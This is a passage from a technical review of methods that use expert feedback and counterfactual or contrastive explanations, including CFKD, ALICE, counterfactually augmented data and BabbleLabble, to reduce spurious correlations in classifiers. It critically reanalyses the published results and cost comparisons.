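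CFKD can work even if the original data contain no exceptions, because the program creates them itself. Bender and colleagues found that it still improved the student on two image sets in which the spurious feature matched the class in every training image. Methods that give more weight to existing exceptions cannot be used on such data.

The teacher's decision amounts to a label for the altered copy, so CFKD differs from plain labelling in its choice of images. The program constructs images that the student probably gets wrong. If the student relies on size, most false counterfactuals will be follicles that break the size rule, compared with only 18 in 100 follicles in the original collection.

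### Deciding when the student has improved

Developers normally keep the version of a model that does best on labelled images held back from training, called validation data. When these images share the spurious correlation, a student that relies on it scores well. Bender and colleagues propose a different measure, feedback accuracy:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals the teacher accepts as true}}{\text{all counterfactuals the teacher judges}}$$

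If the teacher accepts 30 of 200 altered copies before training and 150 of 200 afterwards, feedback accuracy has risen from 0.15 to 0.75. The student's answers now mostly depend on features that the teacher considers relevant.

The 2023 paper tested this measure on photographs of celebrities. The student had to recognise blond hair, but in the training images hair colour always went with a slight change in brightness. As CFKD corrected the student, feedback accuracy and accuracy on test images without this correlation both rose, while validation accuracy fell, so choosing the version with the best validation accuracy would have kept the worst student.

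Feedback accuracy has two drawbacks. The teacher has to judge additional images just to measure progress. The measure also depends on the program that alters the images, because a spurious feature that this program never changes cannot lower the score.

### Results on five image sets

The main comparison, in the October 2025 paper, covers five tasks. In the artificial "Square" images, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is spurious. Two tasks use celebrity photographs. In one, the visibility of a copyright tag depends on whether the person smiles, and in the other, blond hair is correlated with being a woman. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph-node tissue with or without breast cancer, and the spurious feature is the hospital, recognisable from the colour of the stain. For these four tasks, Bender and colleagues selected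 1,000 images so that the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of them. The fifth task uses the follicle data, in which they left the natural correlation unchanged.

The table gives average group accuracy in per cent. Bender and colleagues divide the test images into four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature, and average the four accuracies. A student that relies entirely on the spurious feature scores about 50.

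| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond hair | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Random image variations (DiffAug) | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| More weight on the worst group (GroupDRO) | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data (DFR) | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Spurious feature removed inside the model (P-ClArC) | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
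| Penalty for using the spurious feature (RR-ClArC) | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD has the highest score on four of the five tasks. On the follicles, it raises accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%. On Camelyon17, the penalty method scores higher, with 81.3% against 78.7% for CFKD. In the re-evaluation, Delzer and Bender report the same averages for these two methods, but the accuracy in the worst of the four groups differs more, at 68.7% with the penalty and 45.9% with CFKD. A student that is wrong about more than half the images in one group would be of little use to a pathologist.

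CFKD's lead on the follicles is also less secure than it appears in the table. In the re-evaluation, the uncorrected student scored 72.5%, and retraining the last layer on balanced data reached 82.7%, up from 73.3% in the earlier paper. CFKD again scored 83.9%, so its lead over the next-best method fell from 4.1 percentage points to 1.2. The test set contains only about 150 follicles, and the two rare groups, which make up 18% of the collection, have half the weight in the average. A lead this small can therefore depend on one or two images. In the worst group, retraining the last layer did better than CFKD, with 70.8% against 66.7%.

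Across nine versions of the five tasks, CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six and the second highest in two. In the remaining one, a version of Camelyon17 in which only one of the four groups was rare, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged at 75.4%, while accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the October 2025 paper, and many of the study's figures are identical to those in that paper, so the study is not an independent replication.

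CFKD helps less when the student starts from a better model. The 55.3% for Camelyon17 comes from a network trained from scratch on the 1,000 images. Bender and colleagues also tried UNI, a large model pretrained on many tissue images. A simple classifier on top of UNI scored 70.6% without correction and 75.2% after CFKD, a gain of about 5 percentage points, compared with 23 for the network trained from scratch.

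### How fair the comparison is

The teacher in these main results was an oracle, a second network that classifies the altered copies in place of a person. Bender and colleagues trained it on additional data from which they had removed the artificial correlation. They pointed out in 2023 that if such data existed in practice, developers could train the student on them directly and would not need CFKD. The oracle is a reasonable stand-in for an expert who already knows the right answer, but it has also learned from images made by the same cameras and microscopes as the test images. An expert may be less certain about an artificial image that looks slightly wrong. The 2023 paper reported that no follicle data without the correlation existed, so it is harder to know how reliable an oracle would be there.

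The competing methods had privileged information too. All except the random variations need group labels, which record whether each image has the spurious feature, and Bender and colleagues supplied these without errors. They rightly describe this as a disadvantage for CFKD, because someone has to know that size is the problem before anyone can label follicles as large or small, whereas a CFKD teacher can discover this from the altered images. Delzer and Bender also tested the competitors with group labels estimated by a program that sorts heatmaps into clusters. In four of the nine versions, the estimates were too poor to use. With estimated labels, the four competitors scored between 68.8% and 78.3% on the follicles, well below CFKD.

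Other choices favoured CFKD. For the artificially correlated tasks, the competing methods selected their settings using validation data with only two images from each rare group. CFKD could instead rely on the oracle's verdicts on hundreds of altered copies. Retraining the last layer works best with images that were not used to train the student, but in the re-evaluation it had to reuse the training images, with only eight per group in most tasks. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably weakened the method.

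Neither study compares CFKD with plain labelling for the same effort. In the re-evaluation, the program made four altered copies of each training and validation image. With 1,000 images, this means up to 4,000 judgements, four times as many as the original labelling took. If an expert spent that time labelling 4,000 new photographs instead, and 18% of the follicles broke the size rule, this would add about 720 real exceptions to the 272 in the existing collection. CFKD might still produce a better student, since more of its images would be exceptions, but real photographs have no artefacts from image generation. The case for CFKD is much stronger when the correlation is 98%, because 4,000 new labels would add only about 80 exceptions. It is also stronger when new images are hard to get, for example when each one requires tissue from a laboratory animal.

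### Oracle, human, mask and random teachers

Bender and colleagues compared four kinds of teacher on a version of the Square images with a weaker correlation than in the main experiment. The teachers were the oracle, a human, a program with a mask marking the small square, and one that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random. The program accepted a counterfactual if most of the change lay inside the mask.

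After one round, the oracle, the human and the mask had all improved the student, the oracle most of all, while the random teacher had reduced its accuracy to chance. Bender and colleagues correctly conclude that the improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from additional images, but a random teacher is a weak comparison because its many wrong labels would damage almost any model. The random image variations in the main table are more informative, since they add new images with correct labels. They raised accuracy by 4 points on the Square images and by 12 on the smiling task, but had no effect on the other three. An even better comparison would have had the oracle label images that the program had altered without regard to the student's weaknesses, to show how much of the benefit depends on the counterfactuals.

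There is little evidence from human annotators, but it extends beyond the Square images. In 2023, the developers themselves judged altered follicles in three rounds of 100. Afterwards, when the program turned a growing follicle into a primordial one, it tended to remove cell layers, whereas before it had only changed the size. The developers could not measure whether accuracy improved because they had no suitable test data. They also compared teachers on the blond-hair task with the brightness shift, and a human produced about the same improvement as the oracle.

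Anyone can judge hair colour or the brightness of a square, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how accurately a toxicologist would judge altered tissue. CFKD with an oracle also increased test accuracy on images of bowel cancer tissue, but Bender and colleagues did not settle whether the features that the corrected student used made medical sense.

### When the image generator fails

CFKD depends on a program to find and show the student's real weakness. Since 2025 it has used the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), described in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025). SCE combines a diffusion model, an image generator, with a smoothed imitation of the student whose answers are less easily changed by tiny irregularities. It also restores parts of the image that did not need to change. When it makes a second copy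 of the image, it blocks the changes it made in the first, so that the teacher sees a different feature.

The October 2025 paper replaced SCE with three older generators called ACE, DiME and FastDiME. On Camelyon17, SCE raised the student's accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while ACE had no effect and the other two lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%. On the smiling task, ACE was as good as SCE.

Two kinds of failure explain much of this. Sometimes the generator cannot change the student's answer. On the Square images, ACE succeeded in only 3% of attempts. In other cases the answer changes for no meaningful reason. To test for this, Bender and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the student and showed it the altered copies. On the Square images, its answer also changed for 96% of SCE's successful copies, but for only 28% of DiME's. The other DiME copies probably worked only because of a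 quirk in the student. A human teacher would often have nothing to judge in such copies. An oracle would correctly give them the original label, but the student learns very little from a near-duplicate of an existing image.

It is less clear how badly the older generators perform, because their results changed from paper to paper. The next table shows what percentage of the student's errors on the Square images CFKD removed. The October 2025 figures are calculated from the accuracies in that paper, and the October 2026 figures come from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026).

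| Generator | June 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| DiME | 9 | 0 | 69 |
| FastDiME | −3 | 76 | 66 |
| SCE | 93 | 89 | 91 |

SCE was consistently the best of the four, but FastDiME's results went from useless to fairly good within a few months. The 2026 figure for ACE averages four very different runs. The experiments were not identical, and the latest one automatically removes altered images that fail to change the student's answer or look unlike the training images, which may have helped the weaker generators. Developers who try CFKD on new data should therefore check the altered images themselves before asking an expert to judge thousands of them.

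### Judging a kind of change instead of each image

SCE is also slow. In the October 2026 tests on the Square images, it produced about one counterfactual every 50 seconds, so 4,000 of them would take more than two days on one processor. Bender, Kunz and colleagues developed a faster generator, DiDAE, which made nearly 48 per second. On the Square images, DiDAE removed 77% of the student's errors, compared with 91% for SCE.

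DiDAE can also reduce the teacher's work. It uses a large pretrained image model in which certain directions correspond to visual features, and alters an image by moving it along one direction at a time. All copies made with the same direction should therefore show the same kind of change. The teacher looks at a page of before-and-after pairs and judges the direction once, and the program applies that judgment to every copy. With ten directions, two students and 100 copies per direction for each student, the teacher makes ten decisions instead of 2,000. However, one wrong decision mislabels a whole group of images, as does a direction that mixes a relevant feature with a spurious one.

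Most of the tests again used an oracle, but in one of them the first author acted as the teacher. The student had to distinguish railway freight cars from passenger cars, and it partly relied on the tracks. Software had named the relevant direction "tracks", but the image pairs showed a narrower feature, a central view along tracks running into the distance. Two other directions, named "bin" and "travelling", changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate reason for the student's answer. Someone who saw only the names could have rejected the wrong directions. After the teacher marked the tracks as spurious, average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The example suggests that contrasts can show what a verbal label leaves out, though it comes from one person who had helped design the system.

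### Counterfactual feedback to a learning agent

In another line of work, the annotator supplies the contrast. TAMER trains an agent, such as a robot or a game character, by having a person watch it and rate its actions as good or bad. The agent learns to predict these ratings and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) lets the annotator add a counterfactual to each bad rating. The annotator can name a better action ("in this situation, turning left would have been good") or a situation in which the action would have been right ("going forward would have been good if the path were clear"). Here a counterfactual is a change that would alter the annotator's rating, whereas in CFKD it is a change that alters the model's output.

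The agent learns from the counterfactual as an additional example. The training procedure also penalises the agent for representing the bad and good alternatives similarly, to make use of the contrast between them.

Karalus and Lindner tested the method on three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid. All feedback came from a program that had already learned to solve the tasks. With counterfactual actions, the agent learned faster than with ratings alone, especially at the start. The advantage remained when the program gave feedback less often or made some of its feedback random. Counterfactual situations helped less, and with the partly random feedback they were no better than ratings alone. Karalus and Lindner attribute this to the much larger number of possible situations, which makes a random one less useful than a random action.

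A control experiment tested whether the agent was just benefiting from more examples by replacing the counterfactuals with correct but unrelated examples. These helped less, but this version of the training also left out the penalty for similar representations, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the relevance of the examples and how much from the penalty.

Plain ratings are also a rather easy baseline to beat. If an agent has four possible actions, a bad rating rules out one of them, while a counterfactual action identifies a good one. In classifier terms, the annotator has supplied the correct label, whereas ordinary TAMER receives only the signal that the answer was wrong. Karalus and Lindner mention existing methods in which people advise or correct an agent directly, but do not compare their own with them. They also do not measure how much harder it is to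 think of a better action than to press a button, an effort that a simulated annotator does not have to make.

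## Written contrasts compared with extra labels

A written contrast takes an expert longer than a label, so its value depends on how many labels it can replace. In *ALICE*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) tried to measure this with a system that asks an expert how to tell two classes apart and uses the answer to train an image classifier. They report that one written contrast improved the classifier about as much as 13 to 30 extra labelled images. In their main experiment, a person had to think of each difference and write it down.

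### How ALICE uses an explanation

ALICE starts with an ordinary image classifier trained on a small labelled collection. In each round, a program first looks for the classes that the model is most likely to confuse. The model converts every image into a list of numbers, and the program summarises the images of each class as a normal distribution, which records their average and spread. It then compares two classes P and Q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

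$$\tfrac{1}{2} D(N_P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(N_Q \,\|\, M),$$

where $N_P$ and $N_Q$ are the two distributions, $M$ is their average, and $D$ measures how badly the second distribution describes data from the first. The result is zero if the model represents both classes identically. The program picks the pairs with the lowest values.

Next, the expert explains how they would tell P from Q, given only the two names. For the ring-billed gull and the California gull, the expert answered that the first has a black ring near the tip of its bill and the second has a red spot there. A simple parser searches this sentence for body parts and finds "bill". It discards the ring and the spot, so the model gets only the body part and has to learn from the images how the bills differ.

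The program then crops the bill from every training image of the two species and adds the enlarged crops to the training data. It also merges the two species into one class and adds a small classifier that decides between them. Only this small classifier trains on the crops. The expert's answer therefore applies only to the two species it compares, which avoids the mistake of treating a difference between two cases as a general rule, as Dix and colleagues warned. The model needs only the whole image to classify a new photograph.

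### Twelve explanations or 375 photographs

Liang and colleagues tested ALICE on 25 bird species, each easily mistaken for at least one close relative. They used 15 photographs per species, or 375 in total. Their expert was an amateur bird watcher who consulted a professional field guide before writing each answer. The expert wrote three answers in each of four rounds, and the answers averaged 18 words.

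| Photographs | Explanations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 0 | 59.51 |
| 500 | 0 | 66.76 |
| 625 | 0 | 71.26 |
| 750 | 0 | 75.91 |
| 375 | 6 | 70.83 |
| 375 | 9 | 74.46 |
| 375 | 12 | 76.05 |

Twelve explanations did as well as 375 more labeled photographs, so each explanation was worth about 31 labels. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 689 images, which would make the difference between 76.05% and 75.91% one image. With only five photographs per species, the explanations also raised accuracy from 49.76% to 62.80%, which is higher than the model reached with 15 photographs per species and no explanations.

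The extra photographs in the table were selected at random, whereas ALICE chose its questions. When a program chose the photographs too, adding 250 raised accuracy to as much as 73.09%, compared with 71.26% for 250 random ones. Liang and colleagues did not test 375 program-chosen photographs, which might well have raised accuracy more than the twelve explanations did.

### What the expert contributed

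ALICE changes both the classifier's structure and its training data. The structural change needs no expert because the program finds the confusing pairs itself. Liang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Small classifiers | Crops | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 59.51 |
| None | Body parts named by the expert | 59.22 |
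| For confusing pairs | None | 66.47 |
| For confusing pairs | Random body parts | 64.44 |
| For confusing pairs | Body parts named by the expert | 76.05 |
| For random pairs | Body parts named by the expert | 42.67 |

The small classifiers alone account for 7 of the 16.5 percentage points that ALICE gained, about the same improvement as from 125 extra photographs. The explanations are then worth roughly the other 250 photographs, or 21 per explanation instead of 31. This is only an estimate, because extra photographs would probably also have helped the model with small classifiers, and nobody tested that. (Liang and colleagues also give the third figure as 66.74%, apparently a misprint.)

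The random crops are the best evidence that the expert's knowledge mattered. They gave the model just as many close-ups but lowered its accuracy slightly, while crops of the right parts raised it by almost 10 points. This does not show that the expert had to compare two species, because a bird watcher asked only how to recognise a ring-billed gull might also have mentioned the bill. Liang and colleagues tried existing descriptions of single photographs and found no improvement, but the descriptions came from crowd workers who described whatever was visible.

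The model also received information that the label-only version lacked, because the program made the crops from body-part locations that people had already marked in the data set. The average explanation named 2.36 parts, and each pair of species had 30 photographs, so one explanation required about 71 locations. On new data, an object detector or a paid worker would have to find these locations.

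### Checking the claimed speedup

Liang and colleagues did not time their expert. They cite earlier studies in which an explanation took about twice as long as a label, and conclude that replacing 30 labels with one explanation is six times faster. The correct figure would be about 15 times, because 30 labels would take about as long as 15 explanations.

A factor of six fits their second experiment better, in which the model had to recognise the relationship between two people in a photograph, such as colleagues or members of a sports team. Eight explanations raised accuracy from 33.67% to 36.41%, about as much as 105 extra labelled photographs, so each explanation helped as much as about 13 labels. If giving an explanation takes twice as long as giving a label, explaining would be 6.5 times faster than labelling. But Liang and colleagues took these explanations from a knowledge graph rather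 than from experts. The graph is a database that records which objects tend to appear with which relationship, such as balls with team members and laptops with colleagues. The gain was also small, at 22 more correct answers on 802 test photographs.

The assumption that explanations take twice as long is also doubtful for the birds. It comes from studies in which annotators explained their labels for texts they had just read, whereas the bird watcher looked up the species in a book. If a label takes ten seconds and an explanation takes three minutes, the explanation takes as long as 18 labels, so using it to replace 21 labels saves very little time. If the expert also needs the book to label two similar gulls, each label takes longer and the explanation saves much more time. ALICE may well save experts time, but the study does not establish how much.

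### Editing a review until its label changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to write the contrast as a complete new example. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8. Researchers call a data set with such edits counterfactually augmented.

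The edits reduce the influence of spurious features because workers leave those features unchanged. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. With the edited copies added, "horror" appeared in both a review and its copy, with opposite labels, so it no longer helped to predict either label.

Kaushik and colleagues collected 2,440 pairs of reviews and used 1,707 of them for training. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large amount of text. The last three columns show results on outside data, meaning texts from sources other than the training reviews.

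| Training reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 87.4 | 82.2 | – | – | – |
| 3,414 originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| 1,707 originals and their edited copies | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
| 19,000 originals | 93.2 | 88.3 | – | – | – |

With the same number of reviews, the edits lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points but raised it by 3.6 to 5.1 points on outside data. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on three outside sources, and the edits helped in 14 of the 15 cases. The results on edited reviews are less informative because the same group of workers wrote both the training and test edits.

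Editing a review takes longer than labeling one, though, so equal numbers of reviews represent unequal work. If reading and labeling a review takes one minute, the 1,707 edits took as long as about 8,500 labels. Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT on 19,000 original reviews, but they don't report how that model performed on outside data. Their study therefore shows that an edit can be more useful than a label, but not that it is worth five times as much work.

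### The same number of examples, or the same budget

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The edits expanded the set from 1,666 pairs to 8,330. BERT trained on the expanded set scored 20 points higher on pairs with an edited premise, but 4 points lower on ordinary pairs, than BERT trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

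They did not test these models on outside data, but Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) did in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using sentence pairs from ten other kinds of writing. Their model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that had learned from more text. RoBERTa did no better when trained on the edited set than on the same number of ordinary pairs, though it did better than when trained on the original 1,700 pairs alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edited set had no advantage over ordinary pairs because an edited copy repeats most of its original. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one.

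RoBERTa did worse on one test when trained on the edited set than when trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct answer unchanged but introduces the word "not".

To take cost into account, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, compared data sets that cost the same. Their workers changed a few words in yes/no questions about short texts, and other workers checked the answers. From 4,000 questions they produced a set of 17,000. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edited one costs $r$, then $C$ groups, each with one original and $c-1$ edits, cost

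$$b = (1 + (c-1)\,r) \times C.$$

For example, if an edit costs a third as much as a new question, a group of one new question and three edits costs 2 units. A budget of 1,500 units then buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions, instead of 1,500 new questions.

Khashabi and colleagues found that edits were a better use of money than new questions if they cost at most 60% as much. At that price, models trained on edits were 9% more accurate on questions edited by experts and 4.5% more accurate on questions from another collection. When edits and new questions cost the same, models trained on either performed about equally well. They put the actual ratio at a third, because their edits cost $0.20 each and they guessed that a new question "might cost" $0.60. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Bowman and others for the assumption that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one,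 in which case edits lose their advantage.

Both comparisons are with the time it takes to write a new example, but a physician or toxicologist usually has many existing cases that only need labels. Labelling a case is much quicker than writing one, so an edit may take several times as long as a label. In the film-review example, it takes five times as long if each label takes one minute. Edits make more sense where cases are scarce, as with a rare disease, because they add examples that the expert could not get by labelling.

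### Features that the editor leaves alone

Joshi and He (2021) explain why edits can fail in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one of their examples, the premise mentions two children eating pizza and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns the hypothesis into a contradiction. The word "two" appears in both versions with opposite labels, just as "horror" did in the film reviews, so the model learns to ignore it. The model may then miss the contradiction if the hypothesis mentions three children instead of two.

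Editing only some of the relevant features can make a model ignore the others. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and suppose that two relevant features, $a$ and $b$, both equal $y$ in every original case. A worker edits a copy of each case by reversing $a$ but not $b$, which also reverses the label. The product of $b$ and the label is 1 in the original and −1 in the copy, so it averages zero. A linear model fitted by least squares to both therefore gives $b$ no weight, as if it were spurious. Joshi and He prove that a model trained on such incomplete edits can make larger errors than one trained without edits, if the edited features carry too little of the relevant information.

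The counterexamples of CAIPI and CFKD carry less of this risk because they mainly reduce the weight of the feature the expert rejected. When a worker edits a text to reverse its label, the edit reduces the weight of every feature the worker leaves unchanged, relevant or not.

To test the explanation, Joshi and He sorted the edited sentence pairs by the kind of change and trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time, always with 700 originals and 700 edits. They compared the results with those from training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. After training on edits that only inserted words, RoBERTa classified 79% of similar edits correctly, compared with 75% after ordinary training. But its accuracy fell from 75% to 68% on edits that replaced words, and from 69% to 55% on edits involving negation. For the yes/no questions, however, training on word replacements also improved accuracy on most other kinds of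 edit.

Joshi and He found that accuracy on outside data rose when they included more kinds of edit without increasing the number of examples. Collecting more edits did not have the same effect, probably because workers kept making the same few kinds of change. The edited set was better than an ordinary set of the same size up to about 2,000 sentence pairs, after which the ordinary set was better. Hypotheses containing "no" or "not" were also more often contradictions in the edited set than among the originals, which helps to explain the poor results that Huang and colleagues found for negation.

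Stronger language models seem to benefit less from edits. In another test by Joshi and He, BERT scored 60.2% on outside data with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for RoBERTa trained on the film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues. Adding the 1,707 edits to the 1,707 originals doubled the training data but brought no clear benefit. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9% on Yelp and from 71.2% to 70.0% on Twitter, and hardly changed on two other outside sources.

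No one seems to have run an equal-size test of human edits with language models from 2025 or 2026. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few studies have used counterfactuals to fine-tune large language models. Recent experiments mostly use model-written counterfactuals. In *Macro* (2026), for example, ordinary fine-tuning provided most of the improvement. Adding counterfactuals from the best of three methods helped a little more on both data sets, while those from a weaker method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. The gains from human edits in 2019 are therefore a poor guide to how much such edits would help a current model.

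### Written reasons without a contrast

An annotator can also explain a label without comparing two cases. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) introduces BabbleLabble, a system that asks annotators for a label and a one-sentence reason. An annotator might say that a sentence describes a married couple because the words "her husband" appear within three words of the second name. A parser turns the reason into one or more small programs that can label other sentences. The system discards any program that gives the wrong label for the annotator's example or the same label for every sentence. It then applies the remaining programs to thousands of unlabelled sentences, combines their labels and trains a classifier on the result.

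Hancock and colleagues compared 30 explanations with different numbers of plain labels on three tasks. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the true relations and reports few false ones. On the married-couples task, 30 explanations gave 50.1, while 3,000 labels gave 41.8 and 10,000 gave 55.0. The next table gives estimates, based on such figures, of how many labels an explanation replaced, and includes ALICE for comparison.

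| Task | Source of the explanations | Explanations | Labels with a similar result | Labels per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (ALICE) | An amateur bird watcher | 12 | 375 | 31 |
| Relationships in photographs (ALICE) | A knowledge graph | 8 | 105 | 13 |
| Married couples (BabbleLabble) | Graduate students | 30 | 3,000–10,000 | 100–333 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases (BabbleLabble) | Existing program code, rewritten as sentences | 30 | 1,000–3,000 | 33–100 |
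| Proteins affected by certain enzymes (BabbleLabble) | Annotators with domain expertise | 30 | 150–300 | 5–10 |

Hancock and colleagues say that BabbleLabble makes training 5 to 100 times faster, but they calculated this as if each explanation took as long as a label. In their measurements, 30 explanations took as long as 60 labels, so the speedup in time is about half as large, or roughly 2.5 to 50 times.

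The number of labels needed to match a set of explanations depends heavily on the task. Only 8% of the sentences with two names described a married couple, so 60 random labels would include about five positive examples, and a classifier can learn little from those. A rule about the word "husband" finds many more positive examples among the 22,195 unlabelled sentences. In the protein task, where the annotators were experts in the subject, 22% of the sentences were positive and explanations had the smallest advantage.

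Much of the benefit also comes from the unlabelled sentences. When Hancock and colleagues used the parsed reasons only as extra features of the labelled examples, the score in the protein task fell from 47.3 to 36.7, below the 39.3 achieved with 30 plain labels. Correcting the parser's errors by hand raised the 36.7 to 44.0. All versions, including those trained on plain labels, also needed between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples to choose the training settings. An expert with time for only 30 explanations would not have these labelled examples.

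The reasons in BabbleLabble don't name an alternative, but in two of its three tasks each one replaced more labels than an explanation in ALICE did. In the protein task, each replaced fewer. This does not prove that contrasts are useless, because the two systems use explanations in completely different ways. An explicit contrast could also add little when there are only two classes, since a reason for "married" is already a reason for "married rather than not married". The answer to "why a ring-billed gull?" depends much more on the alternative when there are 25 bird species.

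### Marked words

Annotators can also give a reason without a contrast by marking the words that justify a label. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained BERT on 1,200 film reviews marked this way. One training method made the model predict the marks along with the label, and the other made it classify a review from the extracted words alone. On Amazon reviews, accuracy rose from 78.1% with labels only to 83.5% with the first method and 92.3% with the second. With the first method, marks on a quarter of the reviews helped about as much as marks on all of them.

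For natural language inference, the marks had no clear benefit. Katakkar and colleagues think this is because a word like "amazing" nearly always indicates a good review, whereas almost any word can matter to whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators marked 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews, but 80% in the sentence pairs.

Edited texts similarly improved performance on outside data for film reviews but not for natural language inference. Marks and edits both identify the words that matter, but only edits show how the text would read with the other label. The gains may therefore come mostly from identifying the relevant words, although Katakkar and colleagues did not compare marks and edits on the same reviews.

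Marking is also quicker than editing. Lu and colleagues report that marking took 184 seconds per review, while Kaushik and colleagues reported 300 seconds per edit. Lu and colleagues' system replaces some of the unmarked words to create new reviews with the same label. People then check which words the trained model relies on and correct its mistakes. With 100 marked reviews, the model did better on all four outside sources than RoBERTa trained on the full set of 3,414 original and edited reviews. Lu and colleagues conclude that their method is 28 times more efficient than editing.

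That figure does not show how useful the marks were, because RoBERTa trained on 100 reviews with plain labels also beat the full edited set on three of the four outside sources. Adding the marks and corrections raised its scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. The calculation also appears to leave out the time people spent correcting the model.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the contrast. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups of experts the same cases and the same amount of time, ask one group "why P?" and the other "why P rather than Q?", and train the same model separately on each set of answers. Adding a third group that spent the same time only labeling would show whether either kind of reason improves the model more than extra labels do.

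## User studies of the annotation screen

When a program supplies the contrast, the annotator has to find the difference on a screen and respond to it. The layout affects how long this takes and can bias the annotator towards the model's answer, but researchers have seldom measured either effect. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2023) counted more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and found that only about 7% had been tested on users. An earlier version of their article, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), describes the results of such tests as mixed and sometimes inconclusive. It adds that other factors, such as how well people knew the subject, seemed to matter more than the counterfactuals.

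### How Mocha writes its counterexamples

Mocha is a tool for labelling short texts, and its developers tested it on people who were training a model. Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, designed it for users who are still working out what their labels mean. Someone who sorts reviews into "price", "service", "environment" and "products", for example, may not have decided whether friendly staff count as service or environment. The tool works in a loop:

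1. The user labels some sentences. After every ten labels, a program searches for short, readable rules that match the sentences with a given label and exclude the others.
2. The program uses these rules to suggest labels for further sentences, and the user picks one to work on.
3. The language model GPT-4o rewrites that sentence so that it still matches the rule but should get a different label.
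4. The screen lists the rewritten sentences below the original, each with a proposed label, and the user accepts or rejects these labels in a batch.
5. The program learns new rules from all the labels.

A rule can combine exact words, synonyms, parts of speech, types of name (such as places) and gaps that any words can fill. One rule for "service" matched any synonym of "friendly" followed by a noun.

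Suppose a user has labelled "Breakfast was delicious" as "products", and the program has learned the rule that "delicious", "good" and their synonyms indicate this label. GPT-4o first lists phrases that match the rule but concern another label, such as "good but overpriced" for "price". It then puts the phrase into the original sentence, changing as little else as possible, which might give "Breakfast was good but overpriced". The rule still labels this sentence "products", GPT-4o labels it "price", and the user decides how to label it.

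Gebreegziabher and colleagues call Mocha's generated sentences counterfactuals, but they are counterexamples to a rule, because the correct label changes while the rule's answer stays the same. Enlarging a follicle, by contrast, changed the classifier's answer but not the correct label.

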